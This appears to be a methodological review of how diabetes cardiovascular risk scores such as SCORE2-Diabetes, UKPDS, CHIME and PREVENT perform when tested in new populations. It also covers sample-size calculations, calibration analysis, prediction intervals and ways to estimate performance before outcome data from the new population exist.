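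Researchers tested 19 scores from seven risk models on 23,685 UK Biobank participants with diabetes, with a median follow-up of 11.9 years. The C-statistics ranged from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.71, and most scores overpredicted risk. Models from non-Western populations did worse. RECODe, a set of equations built on trial data, performed best, with C-statistics of 0.67 for heart attack, 0.65 for stroke and 0.71 for heart failure.

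The overprediction is weaker evidence than the size and length of the study suggest, because UK Biobank participants are volunteers, who tend to be healthier than other people of the same age. A model that was correct for ordinary patients could overpredict in this group. The low C-statistics are more informative, although a narrower range of patients may have lowered them.

### Models from trials and from nearby populations

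The UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) was a trial that recruited newly diagnosed patients between 1977 and 1991. Its Outcomes Model 2 predicts diabetes complications. *Adaptation of risk prediction equations for cardiovascular outcomes among patients* compared this model with RECODe and CHIME at the two Taiwanese hospitals. The researchers tested the original equations on a random half of the 32,053 patients, with an average follow-up of about four and a half years.

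| Model | Development data | C-statistics in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| UKPDS Outcomes Model 2 | UK trial, patients recruited 1977–1991 | 0.57–0.65 |
| RECODe | Trial participants | 0.66–0.81 |
| CHIME | Routine care in Hong Kong | 0.71–0.79 |

The ranges cover heart attack, stroke and heart failure at both hospitals. CHIME did best overall, as one might expect of a model developed on similar records from a similar population. Its C-statistics are higher than most in European tests, possibly because the Taiwanese study included patients with existing cardiovascular disease, who are easier to tell apart from healthy ones.

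CHIME's calibration was still poor. The Taiwanese researchers calculated the calibration slope from observed and predicted risks directly instead of from log-odds, so a slope below 1 with an intercept near 0 means that the model overpredicts. For heart attack, CHIME's slopes at the two hospitals were 0.47 and 0.38, so the observed risk was less than half of the predicted risk. Some of this overprediction may be an artefact, because the records lacked heart attacks treated elsewhere. The follow-up was also too short to assess predictions of ten-year risk.

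The UKPDS model can also underpredict risk. *Estimating the risk of cardiovascular outcomes and all‐cause mortality* tested it on participants in TECOS and EXSCEL, two trials of newer diabetes drugs. Many of them had long-standing diabetes and either had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. The model's predictions for the trials' main cardiovascular outcome were about a third too low in EXSCEL and slightly too low in TECOS, but it predicted too many fatal events in both. Raising every prediction would therefore have made the predictions for deaths worse.

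In TECOS, the C-statistic for heart attack was only 0.56. In EXSCEL, the C-statistics for all outcomes were between 0.63 and 0.72.

### An American score and its rivals

*United States Pooled Cohort Cardiovascular Disease Risk Scores in Adults With Diabetes* (Zhao, D’Agostino and colleagues, 2024) presents a new score developed from four American cohorts. The cohorts included 2,174 people with diabetes, nearly half of them Black, and 339 cardiovascular events. The outcome was broader than in SCORE2-Diabetes and included heart failure and procedures to reopen blocked arteries.

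The score discriminated less well in two other groups than in internal validation. The first group was 1,781 people with diabetes in ARIC, a community study, followed from an examination in 1991–1992. The second was 1,660 participants in ACCORDION, the follow-up of a diabetes trial. (The paper gives 1,160 in one place, but its percentages match 1,660.) The C-statistic for cardiovascular disease was 0.72 in internal validation, 0.69 in ARIC and 0.63 in ACCORDION. For stroke, the corresponding values were 0.73, 0.67 and 0.61.

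The researchers compared the new score with PREVENT, the UKPDS risk scores and the Framingham Risk Score, an older American score for the general population. These are the calibration slopes in ARIC, again calculated from risks instead of log-odds:

| Score | All cardiovascular disease | Coronary heart disease | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US diabetes score | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Framingham | 0.69 | 0.56 | – |
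| PREVENT | 1.38 | – | – |
| UKPDS | – | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The new score had the best slopes and ranked patients better than PREVENT and Framingham. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the existing scores, but the comparison favours it because they were testing their own model and recalibrated it before the ARIC test to allow for the earlier period. The ARIC figures therefore don't show how the score would perform unchanged. PREVENT's underprediction is also a less serious fault than it looks, because a score designed for current patients should predict too little risk for people examined in the early 1990s, when event rates were higher.

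In ACCORDION, the new score's slope was 0.95 for all cardiovascular disease but only 0.25 for stroke. The stroke estimate is very uncertain because it is based on just 60 strokes.

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, a larger study, used more recent patients, though from the general population. It covered over 361,000 Americans, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, and so helps fill the gap left by the developers' own checks. Among 298,276 of these patients, PREVENT and the older Pooled Cohort Equations ranked patients by risk about equally well in every ethnic group, with similar C-statistics. PREVENT was better calibrated, with slopes close to 1, while the Pooled Cohort Equations substantially overestimated risk in every group.

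### The main results together

The table covers the main tests of these models in people with diabetes. The slopes for England use the usual definition, while those for Taiwan and the US compare risks directly.

| Population | Models tested | People (events) | Follow-up | C-statistic | Calibration before local adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | SCORE2-Diabetes | 26,544 (2,518) | Median 9 years | 0.63 men, 0.68 women | O/E 1.04 men, 1.07 women |
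| Hong Kong | SCORE2-Diabetes | 108,726 (14,644) | Mean 8.6 years | 0.70 men, 0.73 women | Low-risk version 17% too low in men, 12% in women |
| Navarra, Spain | 18 scores | 20,793 (991) | 5 years | Moderate for all | Good for SCORE2 models, ADVANCE and DIAL2 |
| England | 22 scores | 168,871 (29,025) | Up to 10 years | 0.62–0.67 | Slopes 0.38–0.74 |
| UK Biobank | 19 scores | 23,685 | Median 11.9 years | 0.50–0.71 | Mostly overpredicted |
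| Two hospitals in Taiwan | UKPDS, RECODe, CHIME | Half of 32,053 | Mean 4.3–4.5 years | 0.57–0.81 | CHIME slopes for heart attack 0.38 and 0.47 |
| US, ARIC | New US diabetes score | 1,781 (449) | Up to 10 years | 0.69 | Slope 0.89, after recalibration |
| US, ACCORDION | New US diabetes score | 1,660 (428) | Up to 10 years | 0.63 | Slope 0.95 |

### Machine-learning models

Comparable tests of machine-learning models are harder to find, and the models tested recently mostly predict outcomes other than cardiovascular events. For example, *External validation and application of a machine learning–based model for diabetes progression* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data from 3,081 participants in an American trial to test a model that predicts which people with prediabetes will develop diabetes.

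*Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* presents models that predict which patients with both type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease will have a long hospital stay. The best model, a combination of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.819 on the training data, 0.753 on held-out patients and 0.728 on later patients at the same hospital. Most of the fall came between the training data and the held-out patients, which suggests overfitting more than a change in the population. On new patients, the model was only modestly better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. These results give no reason to expect machine-learning models to be more robust than conventional scores, but they don't show that such models are less robust, because there are too few results and length of stay is too different an outcome from ten-year cardiovascular risk.

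### How typical are these results?

A registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston lists 1,382 cardiovascular prediction models published up to March 2015. A review of the literature up to 2017 found 2,030 external validations of these models, but 58% of the models had none. Discrimination was lower than in development in 81% of the validations that reported it. The median AUC was 0.77 in development and 0.73 in validation.

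The review also measured how much of its AUC above 0.5 each model lost in new patients. Clinical experts judged how similar these patients were to the development patients, considering factors such as where each group was recruited, the treatments of the time and the length of follow-up.

| New patients compared with development patients | Median loss of discrimination |
|---|---|
| Closely related | 3.7% |
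| Related | 9.0% |
| Distantly related | 17.2% |

Results for the same model also varied widely. The most frequently tested model, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, had 94 validations, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90. So one successful test is weak evidence that a model will work in another population.

*Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (Gulati, Brazil and colleagues, 2021) ran new tests of 63 models from the registry on participants in four large American trials, one of which enrolled people with diabetes. The median C-statistic fell from 0.77 to 0.63, a much larger drop than in the review of published tests, and the median calibration slope was 0.62. About half of the lost discrimination came from the narrower range of patients in the trials and the rest from errors in the models.

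The two studies differ partly because trial participants resemble each other more than ordinary patients do. Published validations may also be too favourable. The Tufts review found that the loss of discrimination was about 10 percentage points smaller when the model's developers reported the validation in the same paper as the model. The results for the new American diabetes score and the Swedish results for SCORE2-Diabetes both come from the developers' own papers, so this concern applies to them. The smaller loss doesn't prove bias, since developers may have access to patients more like those used to build the model.

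Gulati and colleagues also calculated net benefit for 62 of their 88 pairings of a model with a trial. When the treatment threshold equalled the average risk in the trial, using the model was better than treating everybody or nobody in 51 cases and worse in five. When the threshold was half the average risk, 41 of the 62 did worse than treating everyone. A threshold of 10% is close to the average ten-year risk of the Dutch patients, so their situation is closer to the first, in which most models were beneficial. In a population with an average risk of 20%, the same threshold would be half the average, where poor calibration often made using a model worse than treating everyone.

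### Patterns that recur

The most consistent finding is that models for people with diabetes discriminate only moderately. This holds for old and new scores in routine records, volunteer cohorts and trials, whether developers or others test them. Moving to a new population only partly explains this, because SCORE2-Diabetes reached only 0.67 to 0.73 in its own development data. The registry's models started from a median of 0.77, so their discrimination could drop more.

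Discrimination was lower in men than in women in the Netherlands, England and Hong Kong, and in internal validation of the American score. It was lower in older people than in younger people in England, Hong Kong and UK Biobank. The evidence on kidney disease comes only from Hong Kong.

Older models often overpredict risk, but a model's age alone is not enough to predict the direction of its error. Older models overpredicted in UK Biobank, perhaps partly because the volunteers were in good health, and the UKPDS scores overpredicted severely in ARIC. But the UKPDS model underpredicted in EXSCEL, where patients were at much higher risk than those in the model's development data.

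The income gradient in the Dutch study is convincing within that study and consistent with wider evidence that leaving out deprivation reduces accuracy. But the size of the error depends on how strongly income is linked to the causes of disease missing from the model, so the Dutch figures of 1.2 and 0.9 may not apply in a country with different inequalities or less equal access to care.

SCORE2-Diabetes has the best record of calibration without local adjustment. Its errors were less than 10% for Dutch men and women overall, and it also performed well in Navarra. Both are low-risk European populations with well-organised primary care. In Hong Kong, the same low-risk version's predictions were off by 12% to 17%. None of these three tests took place in a very-high-risk country, where the regional adjustment raises predicted risks the most.

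Coverage is uneven for other models too. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a systematic review of externally validated models for people with type 2 diabetes, found only 13 studies that met its criteria, some with fewer than 200 participants. The countries it lists are in Europe, North America, and East and South-East Asia.

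## How is a model tested with outcome data from a new population?

An external validation uses the model unchanged. This rules out refitting it to the new patients, as Riley, Archer and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024). Researchers should make most of the important decisions before they look at any outcomes.

### Planning the test

Suppose a regional health service wants its general practices to use SCORE2-Diabetes, with a risk threshold of 10%, to decide which patients to offer a statin. The test should use data from patients like those whom doctors would assess with the model, who have type 2 diabetes but no cardiovascular disease and don't yet take a statin. Convenient datasets often fit the intended use poorly. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, which recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data leaves a model's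 accuracy at other ages uncertain.

The researchers next choose one exact version of the model to test. SCORE2-Diabetes has four regional versions, and a team that tried all four and reported the best one would be fitting the model to the test data. In Hong Kong, the version without regional adjustment fitted better than the low-risk version, but a fair test of the unadjusted version would need different patients. Some machine-learning models exist only as software, so the team has to record which release it used.

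The outcome and predictors must also match the model's definitions and the way doctors will use it. PROBAST, a checklist for bias in prediction studies, includes questions about whether every predictor would be available when the prediction is made and whether the people who determined the outcomes knew the predictor values. In *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm*, Maung, Trichia and colleagues (2026) tested SCORE2 in Mexico and Portugal and counted symptomatic coronary artery disease as an event. Their outcome is broader than the one SCORE2 predicts, so their comparison of predicted and observed risks partly reflects the difference in definitions.

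### Time, place and care setting

The new patients can differ in several ways from the patients used to develop the model, and a test covers only the differences present in its data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes temporal validation, which uses patients from a later period in the same or a similar setting, from geographical validation, which uses patients from other centres. A third kind of test applies the model in a different care setting, for example using a model developed in general practice on patients at a hospital clinic.

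A temporal test can detect the effects of new drugs or earlier diagnosis, but the patients still attend the same clinics, which usually record data similarly. A geographical test adds differences in event rates, record-keeping and causes of disease that the model omits. A test in a different care setting adds the effects of referral. A model that passes a temporal test in Scotland may therefore fail in Romania, or in a Scottish hospital clinic.

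### How many patients the test needs

A perfectly calibrated model can look badly calibrated in a small study. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a COVID-19 model, assuming that all its predictions were correct. Each test had 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%.

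The traditional advice is to judge whether a validation sample is large enough by its number of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples drawn from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. But precision also depends on other factors, such as the spread of the predicted risks, so the same number of events can be enough for one model and too few for another.

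The newer approach starts from the precision the researchers want. They choose a width for the 95% confidence interval of each performance measure, calculate how many patients each one requires and take the largest number. For the O/E ratio, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give this formula from Riley's work:

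standard error of log(O/E) = √((1 − φ) / (N × φ))

Here φ is the proportion of patients who have an event and N is the number of patients. Suppose the health service expects a ten-year risk of 10% and wants to know the O/E ratio to within about 10%. That requires a standard error of 0.05, so N = 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.05²), or 3,600 patients.

Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026) calculate in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* that 1,154 patients are enough to estimate the C-statistic when its expected value is 0.7, a tenth of patients have an event and the confidence interval is 0.1 wide. The formula for the calibration slope also needs the distribution of predicted risks. The figure for the slope below assumes that predicted log-odds follow a bell curve of the same width in patients with and without an event. Riley and colleagues recommend this assumption only as a last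 resort, when the real distribution is unknown.

| Measure | Expected 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.65 to 0.75 | 1,154 | 115 |
| O/E ratio | 0.91 to 1.10 | 3,600 | 360 |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 to 1.15 | About 3,900 | About 390 |

The health service therefore needs about 3,900 patients with complete data. A study with 100 events would meet the old minimum, but its interval for the O/E ratio would extend from 0.83 to 1.20 even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

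The formulas assume that researchers know whether each patient had an event within ten years. When some patients leave early, Riley and colleagues recommend simulating datasets of different sizes instead of using the formulas. Researchers who already have a dataset can reverse the calculation to estimate how precise their results will be. Maung and colleagues' Portuguese group had 1,216 people and 60 events, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an interval of about 0.78 to 1.28.

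The sample size calculation also requires a guess at the model's performance, which the study is meant to measure. Sadatsafavi and colleagues replace the single guess with a range of plausible values. A team can then choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance that the interval will be narrow enough. They also propose choosing the sample size by how likely the study is to identify correctly whether it is best to use the model, treat everyone or treat nobody. In their COVID-19 example, a related calculation based on the expected gain in net benefit required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. A study can therefore be large enough to guide the decision about whether to use a model but too small to show how accurate its predicted risks are.

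### Incomplete records

Riley and colleagues advise researchers to first test the method, if any, that the developers specified for filling in missing predictor values when doctors use the model. Most developers don't specify one, so researchers may have to compare several.

Leaving out patients with incomplete records is simpler but can make the group unrepresentative. Maung and colleagues included only people with complete data, including triglycerides and eGFR, which SCORE2 doesn't use, so they may have excluded people whose risk the score could have predicted.

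Patients whose follow-up ends early cause a different problem. The Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen estimators give the observed risk for a whole group, but a calibration curve needs a value for each patient. One solution is to calculate pseudo-observations. Researchers estimate the ten-year risk in all n patients, then estimate it again without one of them:

pseudo-observation = n × (risk in all patients) − (n − 1) × (risk without this patient)

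If every patient had been followed for ten years, this calculation would give exactly 1 for those who had an event and 0 for the rest. When follow-up is incomplete, it gives a substitute value for each patient, and the researchers fit a smooth curve through these values. Using the Aalen-Johansen estimator for both risks accounts for deaths from other causes. The method still assumes that patients who left had the same future risk as those who stayed.

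### Reading the results

Riley and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on 2,188 patients from one part of a large trial and tested it on the trial's other 38,642 patients. The C-statistic was 0.81 and the O/E ratio was 1.01, but the calibration slope was only 0.72.

A smoothed calibration curve showed that predictions were accurate up to a risk of about 15% and too high above 20%. The common method of dividing patients into ten equal groups would have hidden most of this, because nine groups had average predictions below 20%. The tenth averaged about 40%, so the grouped results gave no information about higher predictions.

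The error at high risks hardly affected the model's usefulness. Doctors would probably treat a patient with a 40% risk of death the same way as one with a 60% risk, and at every threshold the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone.

Many studies report a Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares observed and predicted events across groups and gives a p-value. Riley and colleagues advise against it because the result depends on the grouping and the sample size, and doesn't show the size or direction of the error. Maung and colleagues obtained a p-value below 0.001 in both Mexico and Portugal. Their calibration plots showed good agreement in Mexico, with slight overprediction at higher risks, but substantial overprediction at higher risks in Portugal. The Mexican group had 95,660 people, enough for a small error to be statistically significant.

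The researchers then repeat the analysis in subgroups, such as ethnic groups or patients with kidney disease. Each subgroup must be large enough to analyze separately. If an ethnic group made up a tenth of the health service's 3,900 patients, it would have about 39 events, and the interval for its O/E ratio would run from 0.74 to 1.35 even if the model were perfectly calibrated for that group. An O/E ratio close to 1 in that group would therefore be weak evidence that the model works for those patients.

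### Testing one site at a time

If the development data come from several sites, internal-external cross-validation can show how much performance varies between regions, which a study in one region can't. The developers leave out one site, build the model on the others and test it on the site they left out. They repeat this for every site, then build the final model on all the data. Collins and colleagues prefer this to permanently setting aside one site, because it uses all the data and shows how performance varies.

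The developers of CARE-DM, the model for older people with diabetes, did this with their four cohorts, but tested the model on only three because most participants in the fourth had less than five years of follow-up. Ordinary internal validation had given an O/E ratio of 1.01, but *Development and validation of the CARE-DM model to predict the cardiovascular risk* reports that the ratio varied between cohorts by more than chance would explain, and that the model may underestimate risk in American populations similar to one of the cohorts. The developers found no strong evidence that the C-statistic or calibration slope varied, although three cohorts are too few to rule this out. These results fit van Daalen and colleagues' observation that average risk differs between populations more than the relative effects of risk factors do.

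Internal-external cross-validation is still an easier test than use by people who did not develop the model, because the same team chooses the cohorts, harmonises the definitions and drops predictors that some cohorts lack. This preparation removes differences between the cohorts, and a new health system may differ in those same ways.

### Why the average can mislead

Researchers combine results from several sites with a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true O/E ratio to differ between them:

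log(O/E) at a site = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average across sites, u is this site's true difference from that average, and e is chance error. The standard deviation of u, written τ, measures the real variation between sites. To estimate μ, the researchers weight each site by 1/(τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of its result. A large site counts for more than a small one, but not in full proportion to its size, because even a huge site gives information about only one value of u.

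A confidence interval for μ shows how precisely researchers know the average. A health service considering the model needs a prediction interval, the range likely to contain the true O/E ratio at the next site. If the average O/E ratio is 1 and τ is 0.2, about 95% of sites have a log(O/E) between −0.39 and 0.39, or an O/E ratio between 0.68 and 1.48. Among patients with a predicted risk of 8%, the true risk would be 5.4% at the lower end and 11.8% at the upper end. Only about 38% of sites would have a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1.

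Those limits apply when the average and τ are known exactly. In practice researchers estimate both, so the usual formula gives a wider interval when there are few sites. The table is for an estimated average of 1 and an estimated τ of 0.2, with every site large enough that chance error within it is negligible.

| Sites tested | 95% confidence interval for the average O/E | 95% prediction interval for the next site |
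|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 to 1.25 | 0.05 to 18.8 |
| 10 | 0.88 to 1.13 | 0.62 to 1.62 |
| 25 | 0.92 to 1.08 | 0.66 to 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.67 to 1.49 |

With data from 100 sites, a model's average ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is almost certain, but its O/E at the next site is hardly more predictable than with data from 25. A report that a model has "an average O/E of 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) across 100 sites" could therefore give a health service false confidence about how the model will perform at its own site. With three sites, as in the CARE-DM test, the formula gives an interval too wide to be useful.

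A prediction interval also assumes that the next site resembles those already tested, as if all were random draws from the same collection. Results from the Netherlands, Navarra and Hong Kong would not give a valid interval for a very-high-risk country. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe how large record databases and pooled studies create new opportunities for external validation. Such data can include many practices or countries, but data from a hundred practices in one country still provide little evidence about how a model performs in another.

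### Finding out why performance changed

Three methods help separate the effects of case-mix shift and risk-relationship shift. They are easiest to compare using an earlier example. Half of the development patients had a 10% risk and half had a 30% risk. In the new population, 80% of patients have the higher-risk profile, and the true risks for the two profiles are 15% and 45%. The unchanged model has an O/E ratio of 1.5, and its C-statistic has fallen from 0.656 to 0.601.

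Debray and colleagues (2015) proposed a membership model, which uses a patient's predictors and outcome to predict whether the patient belongs to the development data or the new data. If its C-statistic is close to 0.5, the two groups are nearly indistinguishable, and the validation mainly tests whether the original result can be reproduced. If the C-statistic is high, the validation tests whether the risk model works in a different kind of population. In the example, the C-statistic is 0.68.

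The membership model measures how much the populations differ, but not whether the difference matters. If the patient mix had stayed the same and only the risks had risen to 15% and 45%, the membership model's C-statistic would be just 0.56, even though the O/E ratio would still be 1.5. The model also can't detect differences in unrecorded variables. Debray and colleagues suggested a simpler method, comparing the average and spread of the predicted log-odds in the two groups, which needs only summary figures from the development study.

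Model-based concordance is the C-statistic that correct predictions would give in the new patients, which Nieboer and colleagues calculated for their brain-injury model. It uses only the predicted risks in the new population:

model-based concordance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over pairs with pᵢ > pⱼ ÷ Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over all pairs

Each pair appears in both orders, and ties count as half. The term pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the probability that patient i has an event and patient j doesn't. In the example, the change in case mix lowered the C-statistic from 0.656 to the calculated 0.583, and the changed risks then raised it to 0.601. The model's ranking of patients therefore didn't cause the decline. This calculation assumes that the development C-statistic was free of overfitting, and it can't explain a change in calibration.

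The method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky can split a change in any measure that averages an error over patients, such as the Brier score, into parts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for no event), so lower scores are better. The method compares the two populations on a shared mix of patients, in which each patient profile has a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the profile's shares of the development and new populations. A profile absent from either population gets no weight.

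| Mix of patients | Share at higher risk | True risks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 50% | 10% and 30% | 0.150 |
| Shared | 68% | 10% and 30% | 0.172 |
| Shared | 68% | 15% and 45% | 0.226 |
| New population | 80% | 15% and 45% | 0.242 |

The score worsens by 0.092 in total. The middle step, in which only the risks change, accounts for 0.054, or 58%. Case mix accounts for the rest, in the first and last steps. The score worsens in the first step even though every prediction is still correct, because outcomes are harder to predict for patients with a risk of 30% than for those with a risk of 10%.

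This decomposition requires individual records, including outcomes, from both populations, and developers often can't share them. Researchers also have to estimate how likely each profile is to come from one population rather than the other. If the populations barely overlap, the middle step describes a small, perhaps unusual group of patients.

Even a precise decomposition doesn't identify the underlying cause. The relationship between risk factors and outcomes can appear to change because a risk factor missing from the model is more common in the new population, because clinics measure blood pressure differently, or because records of heart attacks are incomplete. To distinguish these causes, the health service would have to check how its clinics take measurements and record events.

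### What can a validation establish?

Researchers disagree about which tests justify using a model in a particular place. Riley and colleagues argue that the more external validations confirm good performance in different populations, the more likely the model is to be useful in untested ones. Only broad testing can estimate how much performance varies between sites, and a small clinic can benefit from results it could not have produced itself.

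Many validations use whichever data are convenient. Ten tests in well-organised European health systems may reveal little about how well a model would perform in a poorer country. Even a varied set of tests can leave a wide prediction interval for performance in a new population, as the mixed results of the much-tested heart-surgery model suggest.

Sperrin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that a model is valid only for a particular population and setting, so researchers should test it in data that represent its intended use. Its performance elsewhere is then no reason to adopt or reject it. If the development data already represent the intended setting, a careful internal validation may be enough. This would avoid many uninformative studies. However, researchers may wrongly judge the data to be representative if they miss differences in referral or unrecorded causes of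 disease. Results from other settings are also still of some use, because they show which kinds of difference the model tolerates.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef and colleagues (2023) propose that each site test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly afterwards. They argue that good performance at other hospitals doesn't guarantee that a model is safe at a new one, and that good initial performance may not last.

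Local testing works best for outcomes that are common and occur soon, such as sepsis in hospital. For ten-year cardiovascular risk, a test finished in 2026 uses patients assessed in 2016, before much of the recent change in diabetes treatment. A single practice may also have too few events. With 600 eligible patients and an average risk of 10%, it would expect 60 events in ten years, and chance alone could put the O/E ratio of a perfect model anywhere from 0.79 to 1.27. Regional testing is more realistic, but it can hide differences between practices.

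In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster and colleagues argue that validation is never finished, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time, so past tests can't cover every future use. Collins and colleagues, a group that includes Van Calster and Sperrin, also write that nobody can prove a model is always valid. A health service still has to decide whether to use the model now. It can do so if the claim that the model is valid is limited to a stated population, period and margin of error, and if someone is responsible for checking it again.

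Local and broad results can be combined, so much of this disagreement is about which evidence should come first. Suppose the model predicts 60 events in that practice and 84 occur, an O/E ratio of 1.40 with an interval of 1.15 to 1.71. If earlier tests at similar sites had an average O/E ratio of 1 and a between-site standard deviation of 0.2, a Bayesian estimate from both sources is 1.31, with an interval of 1.10 to 1.56. The wider evidence makes the local estimate less extreme and more precise, but the practice still has good reason to think the model underpredicts risk for its patients.

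## What can be tested before outcomes from the new population are available?

A health service that wants to start using a ten-year risk model this year can't wait ten years to check the predictions. If its older records are incomplete, it may have its patients' predictors but no usable outcomes. Several methods can still show how the model might fail, and most of them use outcomes from the development population in place of the missing ones.

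| Method | Needed from the new population | Needed from the development population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap check | Predictors | Predictors | Share of patients unlike any in the development data |
| Reweighting | Predictors | Predictors and outcomes | Expected performance with the new mix of patients |
| Estimation from summary statistics | Averages and percentages | Predictors and outcomes | Expected performance with the new mix of patients |
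| Worst-group search | Nothing | Predictors and outcomes | Performance in the worst group of a chosen size |
| Bounding a specified change | A judgement about what might change | Predictors and outcomes | Worst performance under that change |
| Stress test | Typical gaps and errors in its records | Predictors, and ideally outcomes | Effect of those gaps and errors |

### Checking for similar patients

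An overlap check compares the new patients' predictors with those in the development data. The simplest version compares one predictor at a time. Suppose 60 of a service's 1,000 patients with type 2 diabetes are under 40. SCORE2-Diabetes was developed using data only from people over 40, so its predictions for these 60 patients are extrapolations.

Checking predictors separately misses unusual combinations. A 42-year-old with an eGFR of 20 might be within the range for both age and eGFR, even if the development data include nobody that young with such poor kidney function. To find such patients, researchers can use a membership model, which estimates from the predictors alone the probability that a patient comes from the new population rather than the development data. If that probability is close to 1, the development data contain few similar patients.

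The model may still predict accurately for a patient outside the range, since blood pressure probably has much the same effect at 39 as at 41. Information missing from the records may make predictions inaccurate even for patients within the range.

### Reweighting the development patients

If the populations overlap, researchers can make the development data resemble the new population by giving each development patient a weight:

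weight = share of the patient's profile in the new population / its share in the development population

In the earlier two-group example, half of the 1,600 development patients had a 10% risk and half had a 30% risk, while 80% of the new population had the higher-risk profile. Each higher-risk development patient therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each lower-risk patient gets 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The 240 events in the higher-risk group count as 384, and the 80 in the lower-risk group count as 32. The weighted C-statistic is 0.583 and the O/E ratio is 1. These values are correct for the new population if each profile carries the same risk in both populations.

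Reweighting can also reveal errors that cancel out in the development data, as with the earlier model that predicted risks of 12% and 28% instead of 10% and 30%.

Large weights make the estimate imprecise. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. In this example, it is 1,176. If 5% of the development patients had the higher-risk profile but half of the new population did, it would fall to 304, because 80 patients would account for half the total weight.

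### When only averages are available

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing patients' records, but many publish tables of average ages and the percentages of patients with each condition. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) uses such tables to estimate how well a model would perform there. The algorithm looks for weights that make the development patients' averages match the published ones. Usually many sets of weights would work, so it chooses the set closest to equal weights, then calculates the model's performance on the weighted patients.

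This choice assumes that the new population differs from the development population no more than the published figures require. The method also requires overlap between the two populations. If the new hospital has patients with a condition that no development patient has, no weights can match its figures. The algorithm can detect this failure, but not every lack of overlap.

El-Hay and Yanover first tested the method on simulated data. With 5,000 patients per dataset, the average AUC fell from about 0.84 in the development population to 0.73 in the new one. The estimates were off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between predictors changed little, and by 0.043 when they changed a lot. The weights couldn't account for changes in correlations because tables of averages don't include them.

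The researchers also used British general-practice data to estimate how well stroke scores would perform for women with an irregular heart rhythm in other databases. For one score, the confidence interval of the estimate included the true AUC in three of six databases. In two others, the interval did not include the true AUC, but the estimate was closer to it than the British AUC was.

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, ran a larger test on five American databases, with between 205,789 and 3.3 million patients each. The models predicted five outcomes, including fractures and seizures, in the year after a diagnosis of depression. For most models that used age, sex and 84 predictors from patients' medical histories, the estimated AUROC was closer to the true value than the development AUROC was. For models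 with only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away. In some of those cases, the software had given no estimate for the larger model because of a possible lack of overlap, so the populations probably differed greatly in ways that age and sex alone did not show.

Estimates of the Brier score were very accurate for both kinds of model, but this is weak evidence that the method can predict calibration. The outcomes occurred in fewer than 5% of patients, and the Brier score for a rare outcome depends mostly on how common the outcome is.

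The American test also used figures that a service without outcomes wouldn't have, because they gave the frequency of each condition separately for patients with and without the outcome. In the two-group example, suppose the true risks in the new population have risen to 15% and 45%. If the service could report its event rate and the share of higher-risk patients among those with and without an event, the method would give the correct O/E ratio of 1.5. If it could report only that 80% of its patients are higher-risk, the method would give a ratio of 1.

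El-Hay and colleagues expect that real external validation will usually still be needed. They recommend the method for comparing candidate models and ruling out poor ones early.

### Searching for the groups where the model does worst

A service may not yet know which patients it will have. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a model performs in the worst group that makes up at least a chosen share of the population, such as 5%. The researchers choose the attributes that can define a group, such as age, income and kidney function, and calculate the model's error for each patient. They then train a second model to predict that error from the attributes, and average it over the 5% of patients with the highest predicted errors. (The full method adds a correction for mistakes in the second model.)

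Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse: they set the largest acceptable error and find the smallest group size at which even the group with the highest error stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. If the size is 10% of the population, the model performs acceptably in every group at least that large.

The researchers applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as three more complex models at every group size, so they found no reason to prefer the complex ones. But in the worst 5% of patients, the error was up to six times the average.

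In a test on satellite images, the method also predicted which of four models would be most accurate on later images. All four were about 60% accurate on images from 2002–2013. The one with the best worst-group results was the most accurate on images from 2016–2018, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others.

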